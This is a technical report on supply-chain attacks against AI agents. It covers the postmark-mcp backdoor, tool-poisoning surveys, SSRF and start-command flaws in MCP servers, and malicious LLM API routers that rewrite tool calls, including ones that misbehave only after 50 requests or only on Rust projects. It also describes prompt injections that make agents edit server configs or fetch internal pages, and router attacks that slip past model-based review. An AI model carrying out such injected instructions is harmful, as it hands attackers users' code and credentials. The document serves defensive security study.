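A team that pins a package installs one exact version and refuses others until it has reviewed them. Pinning postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would have prevented the backdoor from being installed. Pinning also helps when an outsider takes over a genuine project, as with the hijacked releases of LiteLLM, a widely used LLM API router. But a team that first installed postmark-mcp on 18 September and pinned the latest version would have kept the backdoor, because pinning preserves whatever the team approved. It also preserves flaws that an honest author has since fixed.

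A team can use a hash to confirm that the package it downloaded is the one it approved. It needs to pin the package's own dependencies too. A two-week waiting period for new packages would also have kept postmark-mcp out, because it was no longer on npm ten days after its first upload.

An agent's program can also compute a hash of each tool's description and input fields when the user approves them, then block the tool if the hash changes. This catches malicious text added later, but it would have missed the postmark-mcp backdoor, which changed neither the description nor the input fields. Checking the version number that the server reported to clients would not have revealed the change either, because it was still set to 1.0.0 in the code for 1.0.18.

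A digital signature shows who released a package or description and that nobody has altered it since. It might have exposed the imitation of Postmark if users had known whose signature to expect. But an author can also sign malware, and so can anyone who steals the signing key.

Kraishan recommends asking the user for approval again when a remote server moves to another host, and showing what changed between versions. This works only if the agent's program can detect the change. It also adds prompts for people who, as the Cowork case showed, already approve nearly everything.

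| Control | What it checks | postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | Changed code on a remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version and package hash | The code on the user's machine | Blocks it if the team approved an earlier version | Has no code to check |
| Hash of tool descriptions | The text and input fields the model receives | Misses it | Misses it unless the text also changes |
| Signature | The publisher and the signed content | May expose the impostor | Identifies the operator but not the code |
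| Renewed approval | Changes that the agent's program can detect | Helps if someone reads the new code | Gives no prompt |

If the developer of postmark-mcp had offered it as a remote server, he could have added the hidden copy on his own computer without changing the web address, the tool descriptions or their signatures. Every check would still have passed. A user could have sent a test email and looked for the copy in Postmark's logs, but the developer could have waited until a customer had sent a few hundred emails before copying any.

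### How common malicious servers are

The figures in Chu's 2026 survey are hard to trace to measurements. Chu credits Hou and colleagues with finding poisoned tool descriptions in 5% of MCP servers, but Kraishan describes that work as a map of the MCP life cycle with sixteen threat scenarios and mentions no such count. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* reports similar percentages from Equixly, a company that sells security testing. Chu and Equixly both list command injection at 43%, but Equixly's 5% covers miscellaneous problems. If Chu's numbers came from Equixly, the 5% does not measure tool poisoning.

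Chu also reports 47 malicious MCP servers on public registries, but cites a paper whose title refers to malicious agent skills. Chu says Hasan and colleagues sampled more than 200 servers, while Kraishan says they sampled 1,899 and that 7.2% had general vulnerabilities, which are distinct from malice.

Scans of registries have found very few poisoned descriptions. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) extracted 31,058 tools from servers in four registries and flagged 18 servers for suspicious tool names or descriptions. Five cases looked like honest mistakes, in which a developer wrote a description that called another tool without realising that this could confuse a model. They also found 833 servers in the same registries that had exploitable flaws.

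Kraishan searched for poisoned descriptions in the source code of 14,353 servers and found none. With 95% confidence, that would put the true rate below 0.027%. But the scanner looked for known kinds of suspicious wording, so it could miss disguised instructions. It also extracted tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. Counting only those repositories raises the upper limit to about 0.09%.

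*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a much higher rate. Its researchers tested 414 running servers found on the internet in July 2026 and flagged 47 of them, or 11%, for tool poisoning. The match with Chu's 47 is a coincidence, since Chu's survey ends in April. Running servers can send descriptions that don't appear in their public code, which may explain part of the difference. The scanner may also have used a broader definition, and a flag doesn't prove that the author meant harm. The set of running servers also changes quickly. Of 464 servers the researchers had confirmed in one search, 193 were missing three days later.

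None of these counts would include postmark-mcp, because its tool descriptions were clean and Kraishan's scanner has no category for a server that adds a hidden recipient to emails. A low rate of poisoned descriptions is therefore little evidence about how common malicious code is. Users also can't rely on other people to have checked the code, because the median server in the official registry has one star on GitHub.

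### Remote servers behind shared gateways

*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) examines who carries the traffic of remote MCP servers and how much an outsider can learn about those servers. Sohail tried to reach 29 servers from the official registry and 150 from Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers. The Smithery sample was split equally among heavily, moderately and little-used servers. Only 76 of the 179 servers were reachable, and 65 of those had addresses on Cloudflare's network.

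Sohail summarises this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's share. A value of 1 means that one company has everything, and the study treats anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated. Three other networks had three servers each and two had one, so the index was

(65² + 3 × 3² + 2 × 1²) / 76² ≈ 0.736.

Much of this concentration comes from the sample. Smithery supplied 56 of the 76 servers, all under one domain. If all 56 were on Cloudflare, as the shared domain suggests, the other 20 servers included nine on Cloudflare, and their index was only

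(9² + 3 × 3² + 2 × 1²) / 20² = 0.275.

The other sample was also small. Kraishan's census found a remote address in 35.9% of the registry's 72,606 version records, which suggests there were far more than 29 remote servers by August 2026. Sohail's date of June 2025 for the measurements is probably wrong, because the registry's earliest records are from September 2025. A Cloudflare address doesn't show where a server's code runs, because Cloudflare also relays traffic for machines elsewhere.

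If a team connects its agent to five Smithery servers, all five could stop working when Smithery has an outage, even if a different developer wrote each one. Smithery also handles logins for the servers it hosts, so an intruder in its gateway could affect many of them at once.

Logins also prevent outsiders from inspecting the servers. Of the 76 reachable servers, 63 required a login before listing their tools, and six connections failed. Sohail scanned the other seven for poisoned descriptions, and the scanner rated them all safe. Seven servers are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if a third of all such servers were poisoned, a random sample of seven would be clean about 6% of the time ((2/3)^7 ≈ 0.06).

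Sohail proposes a public log of signed tool descriptions, similar to the logs that record website certificates. Outsiders could then check a server's descriptions without an account and see when they changed. Customers with accounts can already read the current descriptions, but neither an account nor the log would show them the code that handles their data.

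## MCP servers with exploitable flaws

An MCP server can undo an agent's isolation even when its developer is honest. The backdoor in postmark-mcp was deliberate, but an ordinary programming mistake can also let an attacker make a server run commands, contact internal systems or expose a database. Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, reports 253 verified flaws on 118 MCP servers. These counts cover only flawed servers, so they don't show what share of all servers have flaws.

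### Start commands for local servers

A client and a local MCP server exchange messages through the server program's standard input and output, a method called stdio. The client starts the server by running a command, set in the client's configuration, that contains the program's name and options. Many developers use MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), which are code libraries for building clients and servers, to handle the rest of this process.

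The SDKs run whatever command they receive, according to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (April 2026). If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after running the command.

This becomes dangerous when a product lets someone other than the developer choose the command. OX's researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, a research tool that let users add a local MCP server by entering its start command. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that any command entered there ran on the machine hosting the tool.

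OX Security found other ways to supply a command. Letta, a platform for agents with memory, offered only remote servers in its interface but accepted a local one when the researchers altered the request. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building agents, let people add servers without logging in. OX found more than 915 copies of LangFlow on the public internet.

The case closest to the triage example is Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent could edit the file that lists its MCP servers. A prompt injection on a web page made the agent add an entry to that file, and Windsurf ran the command in it without another click from the user. NVIDIA observed that many agent products start local servers outside their isolation. In such a product, an attacker who can get the agent to edit this one file can run a program outside the isolation.

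### Exposure estimates and confirmed flaws

OX estimates that the problem affects software with more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports that it also affects more than 200 open-source projects.

These figures measure how widely the code is used, not how many systems an attacker could take over. A product that always starts the same server with the same command is safe from this attack, even though it uses the same SDK function. As with postmark-mcp, the download count also includes repeat installs. By July, the main official SDKs had close to 500 million downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

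The confirmed findings are much smaller, but still serious. OX ran commands on six live platforms and lists flaws in ten products, each with a CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue of software flaws. One number appears twice, so only nine are distinct. OX marks three products as patched (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT), one as carrying a warning, and the other six only as reported.

Smimite, whose team audited its own MCP server after reading the report, considers it worth reading but says the headline suggests a broader flaw than OX found. OX found that some products let untrusted people set the start command.

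### Who should check the command

OX repeatedly asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the SDKs. It proposed that developers define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from those. Alternatively, the SDK could refuse arbitrary commands unless the developer set an option whose name warned of the danger. OX argues that tens of thousands of developers, most of them not security experts, can't be expected to find and fix the same problem separately.

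Anthropic declined and called the behaviour expected. It told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". It also considers the stdio design a secure default and leaves input checking to developers. ITPro reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters. LangChain, whose adapter passes commands to Anthropic's code, also called the behaviour expected.

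Anthropic's point about permission applies to an editor that requires the user's approval before changing a configuration file, but not to LangFlow, where the attacker enters the command and no one else has to approve it. According to OX, the user in Windsurf never saw what would change.

But one of OX's own tests shows that limits on commands can fail. Flowise, another tool for building agents, permitted only certain programs and removed special characters. OX bypassed these limits in one step because a permitted program has an option that runs other commands. Allowing only complete commands with fixed options would have stopped this attack, but it would also stop users from adding servers the developer hadn't foreseen.

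Anthropic is right that an SDK made to start programs can't tell which program a developer wants. The warning option still seems worth adding because a code reviewer could search for it. It wouldn't stop every attack, since developers who want users to enter their own commands would switch it on.

Model Context Protocol's security guidance is close to Anthropic's position, describing stdio as "not inherently vulnerable". It requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the user the full, exact command and get approval, but only recommends running the server in a sandbox. Approval alone is a weak safeguard when users accept nearly every request.

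### How a server can reach what the agent can't

Many MCP servers offer a tool that fetches the web page at an address the agent supplies. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets the server to request an address that the attacker couldn't reach directly.

Suppose the triage team adds a page-fetching MCP server and runs it on a cloud machine inside the company's network. A suspicious file contains a prompt injection with instructions to open an internal administration page. The agent's environment would block a direct request for the page, but the allowlist lets the agent send the address to the MCP server as a tool argument because the server is an approved destination. The server then requests the page from inside the company's network, where the agent's restrictions don't apply, and returns the contents to the agent.

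The same tool can also send the data out, because the agent can make the server fetch a page from the attacker's site with the stolen text in the web address. A tool that looks read-only can therefore provide two conditions of the lethal trifecta, access to private data and a way to send it out.

Cloud access keys are an especially valuable target. Large cloud providers offer an internal address where programs can get information about the machine they run on, often including temporary keys to the customer's account. Outsiders can't normally reach this address, but an attacker can use a flawed server on the machine to reach it. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* warns that one mishandled address can give an attacker a foothold in a cloud account or control of a developer's laptop.

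If another company hosts the MCP server, SSRF exposes that company's internal systems rather than the team's. If the server runs on the user's computer, SSRF can expose programs that accept connections only from that computer.

### The October disclosures

Five organisations had fixed SSRF flaws in their MCP servers by October 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*. They were Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported the flaws in all five organisations' servers.

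Google's MCP server, which connects agents to databases, did not check the network addresses of its targets or properly restrict redirects, so a crafted argument could send its requests to an internal system. The flaw is rated 8.0 out of 10 for severity and affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google's fix lets operators specify allowed and blocked address ranges, and it guards against domains that resolve to a different address after the check.

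JPMorgan's documentation search server had two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against an allowlist, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. A review of the original project, or of only the first tool, would therefore have missed the flaw.

Google confirms its flaw in a public advisory and credits Mohiuddin. Stanciuc's account of the other fixes relies largely on what Mohiuddin wrote. He also says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, have unresolved findings.

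Mohiuddin had predicted in May that if this mistake had a structural cause, teams with no shared code would make it too. The five cases fit his prediction, but he was looking for the flaw, and his list of cases doesn't show how many teams avoided it. His preprint from that month, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), is about attackers who enter through one agent protocol and use it to gain access through another. The five cases don't test that broader idea, because each involves SSRF in a single MCP server.

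### Address checks that fail

Even developers who check addresses can miss internal ones. An attacker can write an internal address in an unusual number format, or supply a harmless address that redirects to an internal one. The Model Context Protocol's guidance advises developers not to write these checks themselves, because custom code often misses such tricks.

mcp-fetch-server 1.1.0 has a flaw in the functions that validate addresses, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026). The listing, dated 2 December 2026, gives a severity score of 9.2 and lists no known exploitation. Version 1.2.0 is not affected.

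IBM reported a flaw in ContextForge, its gateway for MCP servers. The gateway checked a tool's address when a user registered the tool but not when someone later called it, which is the same gap between check and use described in the first section. A user with few privileges could register a harmless domain, then point it at an internal system. Tests that covered only registration would have missed the flaw.

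### Akamai's review of official servers

Akamai, which sells internet infrastructure and security services, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers. It built an automated tool, partly based on AI, to examine how each server identified its users, limited their permissions and passed commands to the database or service behind it. Akamai published flaws in three projects:

| Server | Fault | What an attacker needs | Developer's response |
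|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris | The server doesn't check the database name, which can contain extra commands | Access to a client connected to the server | Apache released a patch about a month after Akamai's report |
| Apache Pinot, from StarTree | The server runs queries without requiring a login | Network access to the server | StarTree added a login option two weeks after Akamai's report |
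| Alibaba RDS | One tool reveals database structure without requiring a login | Network access to the server | Alibaba declined to fix it |

The Doris server verified each user, assigned a clearance level and checked queries before running them. But it added an unchecked database name to the front of the query, and the validator examined only the first part of the combined text. An attacker could therefore put commands in the name. This is SQL injection, which Willison compared to prompt injection. A test with ordinary database names would not have revealed the flaw.

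Pinot's server checked only that queries began with "SELECT", the database command for reading data. Akamai says the flaw had the maximum severity score of 10.0 and could allow a full takeover of the database. Turning on the login option makes an attack harder, but Akamai says the weak query check is still in the code.

An attacker can exploit the Pinot and Alibaba flaws without manipulating an agent. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* explains that an MCP server is a web API and accepts requests from any client able to send them.

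Akamai calls the three projects representative of a broader problem but gives no total for the flaws its tool found, so dividing three by 300 would not give a reliable rate. The review does show that OX's advice to install MCP servers only from official directories doesn't protect a team from mistakes in an official server. The advice does help against impostors, a risk OX demonstrated by getting a trial malicious server into nine of 11 registries.

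### What the July revision changed about state

MCP's maintainers released a major revision of the specification on 28 July 2026. The changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes a narrow protection against SSRF. A tool's input schema can now refer to definitions stored elsewhere, and software that reads the schema must not automatically fetch them from outside addresses. The changelog contains no limits on start commands and no rule that every server must require a login.

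The largest change concerns state, the information a server keeps between requests. Previously, a remote server could give each client a session ID, which the client sent with every later request. The revision removes these sessions. A server that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now creates an identifier called a handle and returns it in a tool result. The model passes the handle back as an argument in later calls.

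The maintainers made this change mainly so that any copy of a server could answer any request. Model Context Protocol (2026) also describes the model's ability to see handles and pass them between tools as an advantage. Akamai notes that removing sessions ends the theft of session IDs but leaves developers to build their own secure way of managing state.

*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that a prompt injection could now give an attacker a valid handle. The concern is partly justified, because a handle sits in the model's context, where a prompt injection can make the model reveal it. A session ID travelled in a part of the request that the model didn't need to see.

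But a stolen handle works as a credential only if the server treats it as one, which the Model Context Protocol's guidance forbids. A server that uses logins must verify every request. The guidance also recommends linking each handle to its user, so that the server rejects it from anyone else. Kale's headline therefore describes a server that breaks the rules or has no logins, not an unavoidable result of the revision.

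Linking handles to users doesn't help if an attacker manipulates the user's own agent, because the agent can send the right handle with the right login and the server will accept the request. The old sessions didn't prevent this either.

### What it changed about authorisation

Many remote MCP servers use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant access without giving the client a password. The user logs in at an authorisation server, which sends the client a temporary code. The client exchanges the code for an access token and includes the token in its requests.

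A client that connects to many MCP servers may use many authorisation servers, and an attacker could run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker tricks the client into sending them a code or token from a legitimate authorisation server. The revision addresses this with a field that identifies the server that issued the response. If the field is present, the client must check that it matches the expected server before using the code.

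The maintainers' release post overstates the fix by saying it "closes" the hole. Authorisation servers should include the field but don't have to, and according to Model Context Protocol's own guidance, the check gives no protection when an honest server leaves it out. The maintainers plan to have clients reject responses without the field in a future version.

Clients must also keep the credentials from each authorisation server separate and register again if an MCP server switches to a new authorisation server. This prevents a new owner of the MCP server from collecting a client's old registration credentials by naming a different authorisation server.

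The revision also favours a new way for clients to identify themselves. A client gives the authorisation server the web address of a document describing the client, and the server fetches the document. This creates another opportunity for SSRF, because an unknown client can supply an internal address. The official guidance warns about this risk and recommends the same address checks and network controls.

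### Which duties remain

The specification and its guidance set some firm rules, but they leave important protections optional:

| Risk | Who has to act | What MCP requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful start command | Client developer | Show the full command and get approval for one-click installation | Whether to run the server in a sandbox |
| Mix-up between authorisation servers | Client developer | Check the issuer's name if the response contains it | Whether the authorisation server includes the name |
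| Stolen handle | Server developer | Don't accept a handle as proof of identity | Whether to link handles to users |
| Token meant for another service | Server developer | Reject the token | How to implement the check |
| SSRF through a fetching tool | Server developer | No specific rule in the SSRF guidance | Which addresses the tool may fetch |

The rule about tokens appears in the Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations*. Requirements like this one contradict the claim in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) that the specification defines no binding security requirements. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, makes a milder and more accurate criticism. It describes MCP's design as flexible and underspecified, which gives developers freedom but leaves it unclear how to use MCP safely.

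Akamai expected to find a common baseline of security but reached a similar conclusion. The protocol's maintainers can require a check, but each developer has to write it correctly, and a team that installs the server bears the loss if the developer doesn't. Before connecting a server, the team has to find out whether the server requires a login, which addresses its tools can fetch and what its database account may do. The team should test these by sending forbidden requests straight to the server, bypassing the agent.

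Even the official SDKs can have flaws in their login code. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported that a malicious server could redirect a client's OAuth exchange and steal its credentials. The maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0.

OX argues that changing the SDKs would instantly protect every project that uses them. But each project would first have to adopt the new SDK version, and each team would then have to install the updated project, which takes longer if the team pins its packages.

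## LLM API routers that can rewrite a model's answers

An agent that uses a hosted model contacts it on every turn, so anyone who relays those messages can influence everything the agent does. A malicious MCP server can falsify the results of its own tools, but an LLM API router handles the whole context and every tool call, including calls to tools that never use the network.

Developers use routers to reach many models with one access key, to switch models during a provider's outage, and to pay less. Some use them because they live where the providers don't sell access. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a 2026 blog post, describes routers of every size, from cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock to resellers on online marketplaces. Switching an agent to a router takes only a new address in its settings. The model's name stays the same, so a team may not see a reason to repeat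 its tests.

### Why a router can read everything

Agents normally connect to their models over TLS, the encryption behind https addresses. TLS protects data between two endpoints, and when a team enters a router's address in the agent's settings, the router becomes one of those endpoints. The router decrypts each request, replaces the team's access key with its own key for the provider, and sends the request on through a second TLS session. The answer returns the same way. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the router therefore holds the whole exchange in plain text.

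A router can read everything the agent sends through it, including any passwords in files and tool results. A router that only copies this material doesn't change the answers, so the team running the agent can't detect the copying from its own side.

Routers can also form chains. The blog post gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller gets it from an aggregator, and the aggregator sends requests through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. Each of them can read and change the messages, but the developer chose only the reseller.

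### How a correct answer leads to a wrong action

Suppose a user asks an agent to save a summary as march.txt. The model returns a correct call to the file-writing tool, containing the summary and the file name. The router changes "march" to "april" and passes the call on. The agent's program checks that the tool exists and that the call has the right fields, then creates april.txt. When the program reports the new file to the model, the router can change the name back. If it does, the model's context names march.txt although the file on disk is april.txt, and no step has produced an error.

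An attacker would change something more useful, such as an installer's address. Changing one or two letters in a package name can make the agent install the attacker's package instead. The download still comes from the official registry, so a domain allowlist permits it.

A prompt injection works only if the model follows it. As Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, a router can change the answer after the model has finished. Such a change works equally well against the recent models that resisted nearly all the poisoned tools in the July tests. The provider's logs would show the original answer, but the team normally can't see them because the router uses its own account with the provider.

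### Tests of 428 routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for routers that rewrite a model's answers. They bought access to 28 routers from the marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in a sandbox, executed every tool call that came back, and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. They also let the routers see planted credentials: access keys for Amazon's cloud that had no real use, and the key to a wallet holding a little cryptocurrency.

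| Behaviour | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under chosen conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency with a planted key | 0 | 1 |

According to the blog post, which covers the full paper, a router counted as injecting code only if it changed a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled, and a cloud credential counted only if someone later used it. The stolen cryptocurrency was worth less than $50.

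Nine of the 428 routers (2.1%) were bad, but this rate is not an estimate for established gateways. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran one of two open-source programs. The researchers did not test OpenRouter, LiteLLM or the private gateways that large companies use. Free routers also make up 93% of the sample, so the combined rate is weak evidence about paid ones. One of the 28 paid routers (3.6%) was bad, and even if the 28 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 18%.

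The study shows that such routers exist and that paying for a router does not guarantee that its operator is honest. It may have missed some of these routers, because the researchers could detect only behaviour that their tests triggered.

### Why a trial run can miss a malicious router

Both of the routers that acted conditionally would have passed a short trial. One returned unaltered answers to the first 50 requests before injecting code. The other acted only when the agent was working on a project written in Rust or Go and running tool calls without asking for approval, which developers call YOLO mode.

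More testing works against a router that misbehaves at random. If it changed 1% of its answers, the chance that 300 test requests would include at least one changed answer is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

But a router that rewrites answers only for Rust projects would pass any number of tests on a Python project. The team could test with its real project and settings, but that would expose the code and credentials the team wants to protect.

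An honest router can also send traffic through a dishonest one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected routers as decoys. Outsiders built them into their own services, which carried about 2 billion tokens of strangers' traffic. The researchers could see 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent was already running tool calls without approval, so a malicious operator wouldn't have needed hidden conditions to trigger an attack.

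### A later test of 20 routers

Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 routers that sold access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). They screened 3,332 responses to coding and setup questions and found no confirmed cases of injected content.

This doesn't contradict the April results. If 2.1% of these routers injected code, a sample of 20 would still contain none of them about 65% of the time:

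(1 − 9/428)^20 ≈ 0.65.

The two samples also differ too much to combine. Wu and colleagues chose services with English interfaces that accepted credit cards or PayPal. They sent each question separately instead of running an agent with tools and credentials, so a router set to act only during long agent sessions would not have been triggered.

Four routers returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. This happened in the first round of tests but not in a second round 11 to 18 days later. An agent's program should therefore enforce such a restriction itself. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for the same request. The researchers couldn't tell whether these routers had added hidden instructions to the prompt or just counted tokens differently.

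A router may also give the team a different model from the one it validated. The researchers asked factual questions that the official model answered correctly and cheaper models tended to get wrong. Seven of the ten low-priced routers gave noticeably different results from the official service for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the differences could come from changed settings or added instructions rather than a substituted model. In the second round, seven of the 35 router-model combinations changed from suspicious to normal or the reverse.

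### Four coding agents behind a hostile router

Fu and colleagues studied what agents do with a falsified answer. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running harmful code, planting bugs, stealing private data and adding malicious packages. They ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three real programming tasks. The router replayed recorded answers from the model and inserted one malicious call at a random turn, so any change in the agent's behaviour came from that call. Each test setting had 400 × 3 = 1,200 runs.

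The router inserted the malicious call in four ways. It replaced the whole answer with the call, added the call to the genuine answer, or added the call and rewrote the model's explanation to match. In the most elaborate method, it used the model itself to generate a new answer containing the call. Without added safeguards, none of the four agents refused any malicious call under any method.

This 0% is not very surprising, because the agents ran in modes that approve actions automatically, and an agent's program is supposed to carry out valid tool calls. Stricter modes also stopped nothing, which is more worrying. Claude Code's plan mode, for example, should let the agent read files but not change them. It enforces this through instructions to the model, which have no effect on a call that the router wrote. Other modes use a model to review each action, but those review requests went through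 the same router. The study left out the mode in which a person repeatedly approves actions, so it doesn't show how many of the calls a person would have caught.

The agents still did most of their work. In a separate comparison with Claude Code and four models, the malicious calls lowered the task completion rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. A developer who checks only whether the bug is fixed would therefore have little reason to suspect anything.

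The researchers then added two kinds of safeguard to Claude Code. An allowlist blocked commands that contained unapproved domains or package names. Alternatively, a second model reviewed the calls over a direct connection that the router couldn't alter.

| Safeguard | Malicious calls stopped | Share of blocked calls that were harmless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | None blocked |
| Allowlist | 30.8–44.1% | 29.7–43.9% |
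| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.8–64.4% | 21.1–25.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.1–62.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40.3–49.9% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8–64.0% | 14.9–20.4% |

The ranges cover the four methods. Every reviewer did best when the router replaced the whole answer. The allowlist missed most of the calls because it checked only domains and package names, and a planted bug may contain neither. Calls to the tool that edits existing files never triggered a review. That tool accounts for 49 of the 400 malicious calls, so a reviewer could have stopped at most 351, or about 88%.

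Liu and colleagues got a much better result from a similar allowlist, which blocked all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. All their samples were of a kind that an allowlist can recognise, such as a download from an unapproved domain. When they assumed that the attacker knew about the allowlist and put the malicious file on an approved domain, every attack got through. The success rate of such a filter therefore depends mostly on which attacks the testers choose.

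The July figures come from three tasks, with one run for each combination of task and malicious call, and the researchers chose the mix of attacks. So the figures don't predict how many real attacks an allowlist would stop. But the finding that unprotected agents execute any valid call they receive should hold more widely, because none of the four agent frameworks that Liu and colleagues tested checked whether an answer had changed on the way.

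### AEGIS and the check before sending

Xie and colleagues propose a router whose operator can't read or change the messages. Their design, AEGIS, handles unencrypted messages only inside a hardware enclave, an area of a computer that even the machine's operator can't access. Billing, user accounts and the choice of provider stay outside the enclave, on the operator's ordinary system.

The client checks the enclave before it sends any data:

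1. The operator publishes the source code of the program that runs in the enclave. The client's team reviews it, builds the program itself and records a hash of the result, called a measurement.
2. At the start of a session, the enclave sends a statement that carries the hardware platform's signature. The statement contains the measurement of the running program and identifies the enclave's end of the encrypted session.
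3. A small program on the client's computer compares the two measurements. If they differ, it sends nothing.
4. If they match, the client sends its request through a TLS session that ends inside the enclave. The enclave passes the request to the provider and returns the answer, changing neither.

The order matters because a check after sending would come too late to protect a password. The enclave program also contains the list of permitted providers, which the operator can choose from but can't add an address to.

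The researchers tried four attacks on an ordinary router: changing a command, swapping a package name, doing either only under certain conditions, and copying secrets. All four worked on the ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. Traffic recorded in the operator's system during a live session contained only encrypted data. The researchers were testing their own prototype, but the result follows from the design, since all four attacks require access to unencrypted text.

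For small requests, AEGIS added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay program without the enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounted for about 2 milliseconds. Over 100 small requests, AEGIS would delay an agent by about 0.6 seconds in total, while a single model call takes about a second. The delay grows with request size, to 52 milliseconds at 1 MB and 183 milliseconds at 4 MB, which matters somewhat more for an agent whose context grows on every turn.

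AEGIS doesn't hide the size or timing of messages. Researchers have reconstructed some of a model's text from the sizes of the encrypted pieces it arrived in, and a router's operator is especially well placed to try this. Padding the messages would help, but the prototype doesn't pad them. The design also requires trusting the hardware maker, and researchers have broken other enclaves.

The measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that it is free of malicious code, so someone still has to read the code. The part that handles messages is 851 lines, which is short enough to review. The researchers planted ten faults in copies of the code and asked coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. A team that uses an agent for this review should connect the agent directly to its model, because otherwise the router under review could rewrite the findings.

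The protection also ends once the enclave passes the request on. One of the three services used in the tests was OpenRouter, which is itself a router and could read those requests. AEGIS works only if the operator installs it, which a reseller who makes money from stolen credentials won't do, so the design mainly helps honest operators show that they can be trusted.

### Direct connections and signed answers

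A team can avoid these risks by connecting directly to the provider. TLS then protects the messages all the way, and the team doesn't have to trust a router operator. The team loses the single key and the automatic switch to another provider unless it builds them itself, but this seems a small loss for a team that uses one or two providers.

Liu and colleagues suggest that providers sign their answers. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool call with its arguments, and a random number from the client that stops a router from reusing an old answer. The agent's program would check the signature before running the tool. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that the researchers knew of no major provider that offered such signatures.

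A signature would expose a changed file name or package, but the router could still read and copy everything. It could also add an instruction to the request, and the provider would return a correctly signed answer to the altered request. The signature would reveal this only if it covered the request too. Xie and colleagues note that when an answer is streamed piece by piece, a signature at the end comes too late for an agent that has already acted on the beginning. The program would have to wait for the complete answer before running any tool.

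| Connection | Can the router read the messages? | Can it change an answer unnoticed? | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary router | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Router with signed answers | Yes | No, but it may be able to change the request | The provider and the client |
| AEGIS | No, only their size and timing | No | The operator and the client |
| Direct connection | No router | No router | The team |

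### The LiteLLM hijack

A team can also run its own router with open-source software such as LiteLLM. This removes the need to trust a reseller but exposes the team to supply-chain attacks. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI.

In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner used by their automated build system. The system didn't pin Trivy's version, so it ran a copy that attackers had tampered with. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The malicious Trivy could read those passwords, and the attackers used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI. They didn't need to change LiteLLM's public source code, so reviewing that code alone would not have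 revealed the attack.

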